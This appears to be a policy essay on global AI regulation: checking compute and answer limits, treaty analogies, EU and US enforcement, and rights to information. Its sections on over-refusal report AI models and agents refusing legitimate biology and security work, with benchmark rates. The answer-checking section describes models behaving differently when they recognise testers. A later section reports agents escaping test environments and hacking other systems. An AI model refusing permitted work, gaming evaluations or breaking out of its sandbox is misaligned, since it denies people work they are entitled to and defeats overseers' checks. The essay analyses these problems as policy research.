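Enthusiasm is greater outside the two leading powers. At the UN's annual gathering of leaders in September, 135 raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models.

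Guterres tried to build on this at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November by calling on member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also wants support for countries that could not implement these measures alone.

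Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", though the tasks on that list sound much like a regulator's. Countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and each would presumably decide what should happen to a company that failed a test. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda.

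In a video message to the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Such a requirement would not need American or Chinese consent, but enough large markets would have to adopt it.

Governments' positions can also change quickly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leaders seriously considered international control of nuclear technology, because the atomic bomb had shocked them. A large AI disaster might have a similar effect. But most of the ambitious nuclear proposals failed, so a shock may be necessary to create a global regulator but far from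 sufficient.

### Checking a limit on training

A government that accepted a limit would want to know that its rivals were keeping to it. Inspectors checking a limit on training would have something physical to look for.

A training run of 10^25 operations would be ten times the cap in the two treaty drafts. In practice an Nvidia H100 chip might manage about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a developer would need about 3,200 of them to finish in 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw very roughly 4.5 megawatts, as much as 3,700 average American homes. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would need ten times as many chips and as much power.

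Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips they counted on site, and use electricity records to see when the chips were in heavy use. A secret building that drew 45 megawatts would be difficult to hide from a rival's satellites and spies, but a training run that needed only 4.5 megawatts could occupy part of an ordinary data centre. As training becomes more efficient, it will be possible to train more capable models with that amount of power.

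Power use doesn't show what a data centre's chips are doing. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look from outside much like one that answers questions for millions of customers. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records from the chips or the software. They could, for example, require the developer to save copies of the model during training, then rerun a short stretch of training from one copy and check whether the result matches the next. But this would expose the developer's methods, so governments would have to trust the inspectors with some of their companies' most valuable secrets.

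Hatz describes a study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Simple technology was easier to share than complex systems, which needed close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Inspecting a frontier training run would be one of the difficult cases.

### Checking a limit on answers

A chip that refuses a question uses about as much electricity as one that answers it. Inspectors would therefore have to look at the conversations themselves, or at the system that produces them. They could use several methods, and each would miss something:

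| What inspectors check | What they could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to their own test questions | How the current version handles those questions | Its answers to other questions, and how the next version behaves |
| Logs of real conversations | What users asked and received | Conversations the company deleted or never stored |
| Company records and staff | Filter settings, recent changes and known failures | Failures the company has not noticed or has concealed |
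| A digital fingerprint of the model | Whether the parameters match the approved ones | Whether users are getting that copy, and what filters surround it |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a model's parameters. Changing even one parameter will almost certainly change the code, so it is a good test of whether two files are the same. It would be less useful for checking compliance with a refusal rule, because a company can loosen a filter without changing the model. Inspectors would also need fingerprints of the filters and the surrounding software, and special hardware to prove that the fingerprinted versions were the ones in use.

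Frequent updates would make testing labor-intensive. Suppose a company changes its model or filters 100 times a year, and inspectors want 3,000 graded answers after each change. If a biologist needs five minutes to grade each answer, that is 25,000 hours a year, or about 14 full-time biologists for one chatbot in one language. The inspectors could use another AI model to grade most answers, but someone would have to check its grading. Or they could test only major updates and accept the risk that a small change might weaken a safeguard.

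A company might also recognise the inspectors. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. A company could similarly make its chatbot stricter with accounts that looked like a regulator's. This might happen without anyone at the company deciding it should, since models can sometimes recognise a test.

Logs would avoid this problem because they record what real users received. To protect privacy, a program could scan the logs on the company's own servers and send inspectors only the suspicious conversations. But breaches would be rare. Suppose that 100 of a billion conversations contain forbidden help, and the program catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless conversations, inspectors will receive about 10,000 false alarms. They would read roughly 110 private conversations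 for each breach they found, and many of the harmless ones would come from biologists.

In one respect, a rule on answers would be easier to check than almost any arms agreement, because anyone with an account can question a public chatbot. The United States and China could each test whether the other's chatbots refuse a request without needing permission. If a model is open-weight, foreign testers can examine their own copy for as long as they like. A government that openly let its companies ignore the rule would probably be caught quite soon.

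Outsiders cannot test a model that is never released, such as one a company keeps for its own research or one in a military laboratory. A state that wanted AI's help with a secret biological weapon would use this kind of model. Checking models' answers might therefore work fairly well against careless companies but give other governments very little information about hostile states. That may be acceptable if the rule is meant to stop terrorists, who mostly have to use models they can buy or download.

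### What nuclear inspection had to count

The Baruch Plan, the first proposal for international control of nuclear technology, failed. Under the plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, countries would have handed over dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. According to the works Hatz reviews, the plan lost support because of Cold War tensions, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

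Fu Cong similarly complained that powers he did not name were seeking "digital hegemony." China would have reason to see Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies as such an attempt. One reviewed work concludes that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, did much better. By then both superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Hatz reports the argument that a broad AI agreement is similarly unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean. They may be closer to agreeing about terrorism than about military power. Neither the United States nor China gains anything if terrorists can make a virus, so a narrow rule against AI models helping them do it would not require either country to stop competing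 in AI.

Inspectors can check compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly by measuring nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors measure material, seal containers and review camera footage to check whether that much could have gone missing. AI chips share some of this advantage because they are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. A model's answers do not, because users can copy them easily and no agreed number of forbidden answers adds up to a weapon.

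Even with plutonium, inspectors had to know where to look. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider rights to visit undeclared sites. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. An AI agreement with good inspections would still need a way to respond to a country that withdrew and kept its chips.

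### Why chemical inspection may be a better model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a large private industry whose products have many peaceful uses. Its drafters faced a problem similar to defining dangerous questions, and they solved it fairly well. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. The lists determine which chemicals countries must declare and which factories inspectors may routinely visit.

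An AI treaty could work the same way. It could broadly forbid companies from knowingly helping with biological weapons, and use a short set of tests that can be revised for routine inspections. The tests would not have to cover every violation, because the broad ban would define what is illegal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the more encouraging parallels. Chemical companies helped design its inspections and wanted rules that protected trade secrets, and inspectors accept limits on what they may see in a factory. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, which gives governments and companies a reason to join. AI companies have similar secrets and foreign customers, and some of their leaders are asking for common standards.

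By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all stockpiles declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared stockpile, and went on to use chemical weapons, according to the treaty organisation's investigators. They could establish this partly because chemical attacks leave victims and residues, whereas a conversation with an AI model may leave no evidence once the company deletes it.

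The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A right to surprise inspections of AI companies could go unused for the same reasons, unless inspectors could start one themselves.

### The treaty without inspectors

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, nearly every country has promised not to develop biological weapons, the danger that advocates of answer restrictions fear most. But the treaty has no verification system and "essentially functions as a gentleman's agreement", according to Fluegel (2025) in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

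Governments spent years negotiating a system of checks, which the United States refused to support in 2001. Talks have since made little progress. Some experts now think that true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, and an observer cannot immediately tell which one is being made. The Soviet programme that Thierer cites was not subject to inspections.

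Answer restrictions have the same problem. An inspector could read the virus question and the model's reply in a log, but would not know whether the user worked on vaccines or weapons. Biologists in a laboratory can at least show an inspector their equipment and explain their project.

If a treaty banned AI models from giving anyone practical help with known weapons, inspectors of an AI company would only have to check whether its model gave that help. They would not have to judge the user's purpose. At least for public chatbots, such a treaty could be verified in a way that the Biological Weapons Convention can't. If the treaty allowed such help for legitimate researchers, inspectors would have to judge purpose after all.

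The Biological Weapons Convention has probably done some good even without inspectors. No government openly defends having biological weapons, and members have to ban them in their own law. An unverified rule on what AI models may answer might likewise give national legislators a common standard and make it embarrassing to reject that standard. It would do much less to reassure a government that suspected its rival of cheating.

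Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel thinks AI could help, for instance by searching public information for signs of a secret weapons programme, but he found no expert who believed that AI alone could verify compliance. By December 2025, when he was writing, the administration had taken no further action. The offer is still notable because Trump rejects global regulation of AI. He may be more willing to accept international checks that use American software to inspect laboratories than checks on the software itself.

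### The European Union's power over models

Governments can use some of these methods without a treaty. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in Europe, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

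Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under the Act, it can also demand documents and ask for access to the model through its online interface or to its source code.

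The EU's AI Act contains no list of forbidden answers, but a voluntary code that accompanies it treats help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk that companies must assess and control. Most leading Western developers have signed the code. If the European Commission found a chatbot's safeguards against such requests too weak, it could presumably order the company to strengthen them. A market rule would then in effect restrict answers, probably for users outside Europe too if the company preferred to run one version.

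The Commission has had little time to show how it will use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU can supervise what a model does for customers but not what it does in its developer's own laboratory. Several of the incidents that worry advocates focused on loss of control took place in such laboratories.

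The EU's leverage over AI companies comes from its market. A company that disliked an order could leave that market, and Europeans would lose its models. The EU's AI Act also excludes military uses, so it wouldn't help anyone check on a state weapons programme.

### The American use of export controls

The United States acted much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued the export order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days later.

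Governments designed export controls to keep goods such as missile parts from hostile countries. American rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which gives the government broad power over a service with users everywhere. Using that power requires no treaty, new law or proof that anyone has caused harm. The government could therefore act quickly, which would be valuable in an emergency such as the release of a model that gave working instructions for a weapon.

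Such an order is also a crude tool. This one blocked every answer from the two models, including answers to vaccine researchers, and foreign customers had no vote on it and no obvious way to appeal. It would not have worked against a Chinese developer, or on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. Lawfare argued in October that such actions amount to a licensing system in practice, although Trump's executive order in June called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The framework lets officials examine top models up to 30 days before release, but in early November the administration was refusing to publish information about how it worked, according to The Information. The United States accepts some official control of frontier models but rejects sharing that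 control. This objection is harder for supporters of a global regulator to answer because better tests would not remove it.

### Who would vote and who could block

If a regulator relied on the UN Security Council to punish violations, each penalty would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto it. The United States and China host most frontier developers, so the two countries where enforcement matters most could block penalties against themselves.

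If the United States and China held vetoes, the regulator could not act against either of them, but removing the vetoes would probably keep both from joining. Great powers joined the UN partly because they had a veto, and it is hard to imagine Trump or Xi submitting to a body that could outvote him on AI.

The International Atomic Energy Agency partly avoids the problem of vetoes by separating the finding of a violation from its punishment. No country has a veto on the agency's 35-member board. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where the veto did apply. An AI regulator could likewise publish a finding that a country had failed to enforce the rule, even if that country blocked any penalty. Other governments could then decide whether to restrict that country's companies' access to their markets.

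Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, so countries without a frontier developer have a large majority. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, and it is divided. In committee, the Russian draft on AI governance won about 58% of the votes cast for or against it, less than the two-thirds that the UN Charter requires for important questions.

Votes could reflect a country's stake, as they do in the International Monetary Fund. The United States has about a sixth of the votes there, and since the biggest decisions need 85%, it can block them on its own. If an AI regulator weighted votes by computing power, the United States and China would dominate it, while weighting by population would favour India and China. The body that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a compromise, in which countries from each region take turns on a 41-member council but some of each region's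 seats go to those with the largest chemical industries. A similar council for AI would guarantee the main AI-developing countries a place without giving them all of the votes.

For most countries, any seat would be an improvement. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Many also lack the means to check what a regulator told them. A government that cannot test a model has to rely on what the company or another government says about it. According to figures Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

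These countries would probably want something in return for accepting limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar promise about biology. Rich countries have faced complaints for decades about how they have delivered on the second promise. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries develop their AI capacity. China's offer of open models may appeal to these countries more than a regulator that mostly withholds help, particularly if their own vaccine laboratories need that help.

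Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, would like small countries to have some power that does not depend on votes. At the Bridgetown summit she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wants this to be a condition of sale. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little bargaining power with an AI company, but a group of small countries that insisted on the same condition would have more. The switch would protect Barbados from a service that had gone wrong, but not from a virus that someone elsewhere had made with the service's help.

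## What overbroad restrictions cost research and speech

Even if states agreed on an answer restriction and could check compliance, the filters enforcing it would block many people who meant no harm. This is hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that people ask a chatbot 10 million biology questions, 100 of them malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 malicious questions and about 50,000 innocent ones, so roughly one in 500 blocked questions would be malicious.

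For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly stop only about one innocent question in 100,000. Small error rates also add up when an AI agent does a long task. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of innocent requests and the errors are independent, an agent that makes 50 requests to analyse a dataset has a 22% chance of being interrupted at least once.

A regulator might still accept 50,000 wrongful blocks. If each one wastes $20 of somebody's time, they cost $1 million in all. If a successful attack would do $10 trillion of damage, the filter is worth that cost as long as each malicious question it stops lowers the chance of such an attack by about one in a billion. This very low threshold explains why people who take the danger seriously tolerate crude filters.

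Restrictions become much harder to justify if some wrongful blocks do serious harm. If one in 10,000 of them delayed a new drug, and each delay harmed patients by the equivalent of $100 million, the five delays would add $500 million to the total cost. To justify that cost, each malicious question stopped would have to lower the chance of an attack by about one in two million.

Whoever sets a restriction has to estimate how much a refusal lowers the chance of an attack, how bad the attack would be, and how much refusals harm the people who are refused by mistake. Nobody knows any of these numbers well. The estimate of how bad an attack would be is particularly easy to abuse, because an official who assumes human extinction can justify almost any filter, including one that blocks all of biology. It helps to judge each tightening of a filter separately. Suppose a stricter setting caught 97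 malicious questions instead of 95 but blocked 250,000 innocent ones instead of 50,000. It would block 100,000 more innocent questions for each extra malicious one it caught, compared with about 500 for each of the first 95.

Refusals probably protect the public most on tasks that no open-weight model can do yet, but researchers who are wrongly refused also lose the most on those tasks.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

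Measured rates of over-refusal vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The benign version concerned an ordinary human protein, such as one that many cancer drugs target. The other two concerned proteins from increasingly dangerous organisms, or toxins. Thirteen models refused 6% or less of the benign requests, while the other six refused between 32% and 92%.

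Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the benign requests, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both refused every request in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7's extra refusals of harmless work brought no gain on this test. Grok 4.20, from xAI, distinguished between the two groups much better, refusing 3% of the benign requests and 82% of the most dangerous ones. But even the most dangerous requests described legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, so refusing all of them is not obviously right.

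In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 others that looked ordinary but concealed a serious hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

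Most of these refusals came from filters that acted before the model began to reason. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. The combinations that refused most routine tasks also refused most hazardous ones, and Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to alarming words rather than to the biology. The test was designed to be hard for such filters, with routine tasks full of words like "pathogen" and hazardous tasks that avoided them. A novice who wants a known weapon may well use the obvious words, so filters could do better against novices than these results suggest.

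*BioTIER*, the SecureBio test, is much more reassuring. Its 144 harmless questions include many on topics close to dangerous ones, and most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily guarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76%, and its mistakes were mostly on questions close to dangerous subjects rather than on general biology.

These results are hard to reconcile for some models. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign tasks in one test and at most about 2% of the harmless questions in the other. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the figures were 92% and about 2%. Differences in the tasks probably explain part of the gap. The harmless questions in *BioTIER* tend to be short and conceptual, whereas the other tests use tasks from professional work. A model that regularly refuses a protein engineer may therefore rarely refuse a student.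 The gap for Kimi K2.6 is so wide that the way one of the teams ran the model may also have contributed.

A regulator should not rely on any one of these tests, because SecureBio exists to reduce biological risks, while the two teams that found more over-refusal work for companies that use AI in biology. Patrick Boyle, who worked on *BioSecBench-Refusal*, described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration", according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

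### What refusals do to people's work

Individual cases show the harm of a wrongful refusal more clearly. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how two scientists asked several models in September 2026 to research a method for removing human cells from patient samples, so that a laboratory can find the microbes making the patient ill. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and every open-weight model they tried answered. An expert in the method gave Opus 5's report 75% and the best open-weight reports 85%, and the cheapest of those cost five cents.

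This was one question with one expert grader, but it shows how little the refusal protected. Anyone who wanted the information for a bad purpose could have bought a better report for five cents. The scientists could have done the same, so they lost little from the refusal.

Users of OpenAI's models describe similar problems in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on the company's own forum. A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside a cell changes while a virus multiplies in it, and the system blocked the answer. Another user had trouble getting a finished manuscript checked for spelling. One researcher's agent, left working overnight before a deadline, stopped partway through with a warning. People with complaints are more likely to post, so the discussion can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. It does show that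 an erratic filter can do more damage than a strict one, because users can't plan around it.

Companies sometimes deliberately accept a high rate of wrongful blocks. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. This disadvantaged biologists but let everyone else use the new model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter.

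An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%. If the filter in the invented example improved that much and still caught 95 malicious questions, it would block about 7,500 innocent ones, and one block in 80 would be correct. But Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Such a filter puts at risk research like the work that led to captopril, an example Anthropic gave. Scientists developed this drug for high blood pressure by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

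Fable 5 also diverted some questions about cybersecurity, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers. Someone who tests a hospital's network for weaknesses has to look for the same flaws as an intruder, and may have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay to fix it. Fewer published studies measure over-refusal in cybersecurity than in biology. Wrongly refusing a question may do more harm in cybersecurity, however, because if refusals delay a defender by a week, the hospital stays exposed for that week.

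Filters can improve without becoming more permissive towards attackers. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the dangerous requests in *BioTIER* to refusing 74%, and its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a specialised tool for screening plans to write or edit genomes. The tool refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but the plans followed fixed templates, and the result doesn't show how many dangerous plans it would catch. The true rate of wrongful refusals could also be as high as 1%, twice the 0.5% in the invented example. A tester would need about 600 plans without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

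### Access for vetted researchers

Companies mainly answer these complaints with trusted access, which lets them keep the public version of a model strict. Jassi Pannu, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, helped design a scheme to restrict the most hazardous biological data used to train AI. Even she says that "legitimate researchers should have access", according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

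OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes one company's vetting process. Only organisations can apply. They must verify their identity, describe research that fits their mission, and use the model only for purposes OpenAI approves. They must also have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue employees and a named person who watches for them, and they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it thinks it necessary.

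Approved users still face limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that vetted customers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons. The company has two levels of access to its specialised biology models, and approval for the lower level doesn't carry over to the higher. In August, Anthropic was setting up its own programme with the American government and had just enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. The government's involvement may reassure Americans more than it reassures researchers in Brazil.

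The controls on employees matter because credentials do not prove good intentions. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American senators and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed any check of his employer and qualifications. Vetting works better against outsiders, who are far more numerous.

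It also leaves out many honest researchers. The virologist in Taiwan couldn't apply with a personal account, and the university had no budget for an institutional one. A doctoral student in the United States with five years' experience in immunology had the same problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, laboratories without a large contract can apply for the specialised models through an academic plan, but only if they are at an American university. The researchers left out tend to have the least money and the fewest colleagues to ask, so a capable chatbot may help them most.

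The doctoral student suggested a yearly check of individuals, based on identity documents, transcripts, publications and a questionnaire. This would be cheap and would help people like the virologist, but it would be weaker than OpenAI's checks because an individual has no institution to watch for misuse or take responsibility for it.

An international version would need a credential that companies and governments everywhere accept, so that scientists would not have to apply to each developer separately. National science agencies or universities could issue it, and an international body could check that governments were not vouching for their own weapons scientists. Individuals would need a way to apply, a deadline for the decision, and someone outside the company to hear an appeal. Companies currently have a strong incentive to reject doubtful cases, because wrongly rejecting a researcher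 loses them one customer, while wrongly accepting an attacker could ruin them.

The scale would be manageable. If 500,000 biologists needed the credential and reviewing each of them took two hours a year, the work would require about 550 full-time staff. The register is a larger worry, because a list of everyone in the world who is cleared to ask about dangerous pathogens would be very useful to a spy or a terrorist recruiter. Each country would therefore probably have to keep its own.

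### The right to seek information

Some critics object to answer restrictions even if vetting works, because they believe nobody should need a government's permission to learn. A journalist investigating a secret weapons programme, or a citizen who wants to know whether a nearby laboratory is safe, has no research institution to apply through. A company that checks accounts may also keep a record of the question and pass it to the police, so some people will decide not to ask.

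This objection can be made in legal terms under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with more than 170 parties. Article 19 protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers" and through any medium. Because the right covers seeking and receiving information, a user can rely on it whether or not a chatbot has any right to speak.

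The covenant binds governments, not companies, so a company that decides on its own not to discuss viruses does not violate it. But if a treaty and a national law require the refusal, the government has restricted its citizens' access to information and must justify the restriction. The usual test has three parts. The restriction must be set out in law clearly enough for people to know what it forbids. It must serve one of the aims listed in Article 19: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. And it must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, so a government may not use a broad restriction where a narrower one would do.

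| Part of the test | A ban on practical help with making known biological weapons | A ban on help with "risky topics" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear law | Probably passes, if the published text describes the forbidden help | Fails, because nobody can tell in advance what is risky |
| Permitted aim | Passes, on national security and public health | Passes for some topics but could cover many others |
| Necessity and proportionality | Depends on uplift and on how much harmless work the filters block | Almost certainly fails, because a narrower ban is available |

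Even a narrow ban could cause problems if it were secret, because people can't follow or challenge a rule they aren't allowed to read. If a regulator published the rule but kept the test questions secret, an independent body would need to see both and hear complaints.

Whether a ban is necessary would depend on the evidence about uplift, meaning the help a model gives beyond what other sources provide. A government would struggle to justify a refusal as necessary if a library or an open-weight model gives the same help. The early trials of attack planning would have supported a challenge to the ban, while evidence that newer models can guide a novice through laboratory work would support the ban. Whether the ban is proportionate would depend on how companies filter questions as well as on how the ban is worded. If companies enforced a ban on weapon-making help with a filter that stopped 500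 innocent questions for each malicious one, a court could reasonably ask whether a better filter existed.

In practice the covenant would restrain the two leading AI powers very little. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main provisions, including Article 19, do not by themselves create rights enforceable in American courts. An American company or user would rely on the First Amendment instead.

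### American law and the hydrogen-bomb article

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, but courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. A developer can argue that it chooses how its model answers, much as an editor chooses what to print. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about how social-media companies select and arrange posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result, wondered whether the argument would still hold if a company left the choices to an AI. A model's developer never sees most of its answers and may be surprised by them.

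In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. A mother had sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had exchanged many messages with one of the company's chatbots. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, but she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

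If a model's output is speech, a law against answering questions on a particular subject would restrict speech because of its content. US courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it has to. Preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, so a narrow ban on practical help might survive, but a ban on "risky topics" would have little chance. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, even about peaceful activities. But that ban applied only to people who knowingly dealt with named groups, whereas a chatbot rule would restrict answers to people with no known connection to terrorism.

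The Supreme Court has held since 1957 that a treaty can't override constitutional rights, so if AI output is speech, American negotiators could promise only a rule that their own courts would accept. If it isn't speech, they would have much more freedom, although users might still claim a right to receive information.

The nearest American precedent for suppressing dangerous knowledge is the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it.

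The judge, Robert Warren, accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building the bomb would take enormous resources. He blocked it anyway because he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would take away some of its freedom to publish, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. A strict biology filter rests on the same reasoning, which is weak because it lets a large enough disaster outweigh any right, however unlikely the disaster is.

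The ban lasted about six months. Researchers found that the government had mistakenly left reports with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. A Wisconsin newspaper then printed a letter from an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, describing the design. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Because the case ended before the appeals court ruled, it did not settle whether the government may suppress information that a citizen has worked out independently.

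Critics of answer restrictions can point out that the lawsuit made an obscure article famous, an effect Bostrom warned clumsy suppression could have. There is also no public evidence that any country built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. But that is weak evidence about biology. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, along with materials and factories that only a state can afford, so the information was a small part of what a builder lacked, which may not be true for someone trying to make a virus.

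The case also concerned one article, which a judge read before ruling. A chatbot filter makes thousands of such decisions a day, nobody reads most of them, and the person refused usually has no hearing, so a chatbot rule is much harder to supervise. Each refusal is milder than blocking an article, which keeps the information from every reader, because the user can still look elsewhere.

### Whether the list would grow

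Many critics would tolerate a ban on a few kinds of weapons help if they believed the list would stay short. They fear that once governments can order chatbots to refuse some questions, those governments will add others, such as questions about drugs, protests or a minister's finances.

Chinese models show that governments and companies can use refusals to restrict political discussion. Pan and Xu, cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that models from China refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese substantially more often than models from elsewhere. Developers can use the same training and filters to block political questions as they use to block questions about weapons, so an inspector who only counted refusals could not tell the two apart.

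The finding is not evidence, however, that a weapons list turns into a political one. China's censorship did not grow out of restrictions on biological weapons, which its refusal standard doesn't mention. A government can censor chatbots without an international rule, but a treaty might make the censorship look more respectable, because the government could describe its own list as an extension of international practice. Under a treaty, it would also already have the auditors and tests to enforce that list.

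Supporters reply that a treaty could list the few kinds of help that models must refuse, require every member to ratify any addition, and state that nothing in it justifies restricting other subjects. Such rules seem to affect how fast a list grows. Governments first added chemicals to the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2019, 22 years after it came into force, after attackers in England had used a nerve agent that was not listed. Under the UN's drug treaties, a commission of 53 governments can add a substance by a vote, and it has added dozens since 2015.

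A closed list is hard to abuse, but it is also hard to update. If models began to give serious help with a kind of weapon that the drafters had not foreseen, ratifying its addition could take years. Negotiators could allow temporary additions only for weapons capable of killing very large numbers of people, and have them lapse after a few months, as the MIRI draft does with its technical limits. There would still be some room to argue about which new weapons qualify, but the provision could not be used to add protests to the list.

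A closed list of what models must refuse would still leave each government free to require more refusals at home. A treaty could forbid refusals on political topics, but China would be unlikely to sign it, and a rule on biological weapons without China would leave out many of the best open-weight models. Negotiators would probably have to choose between protecting speech in China and gaining its help against biological weapons.

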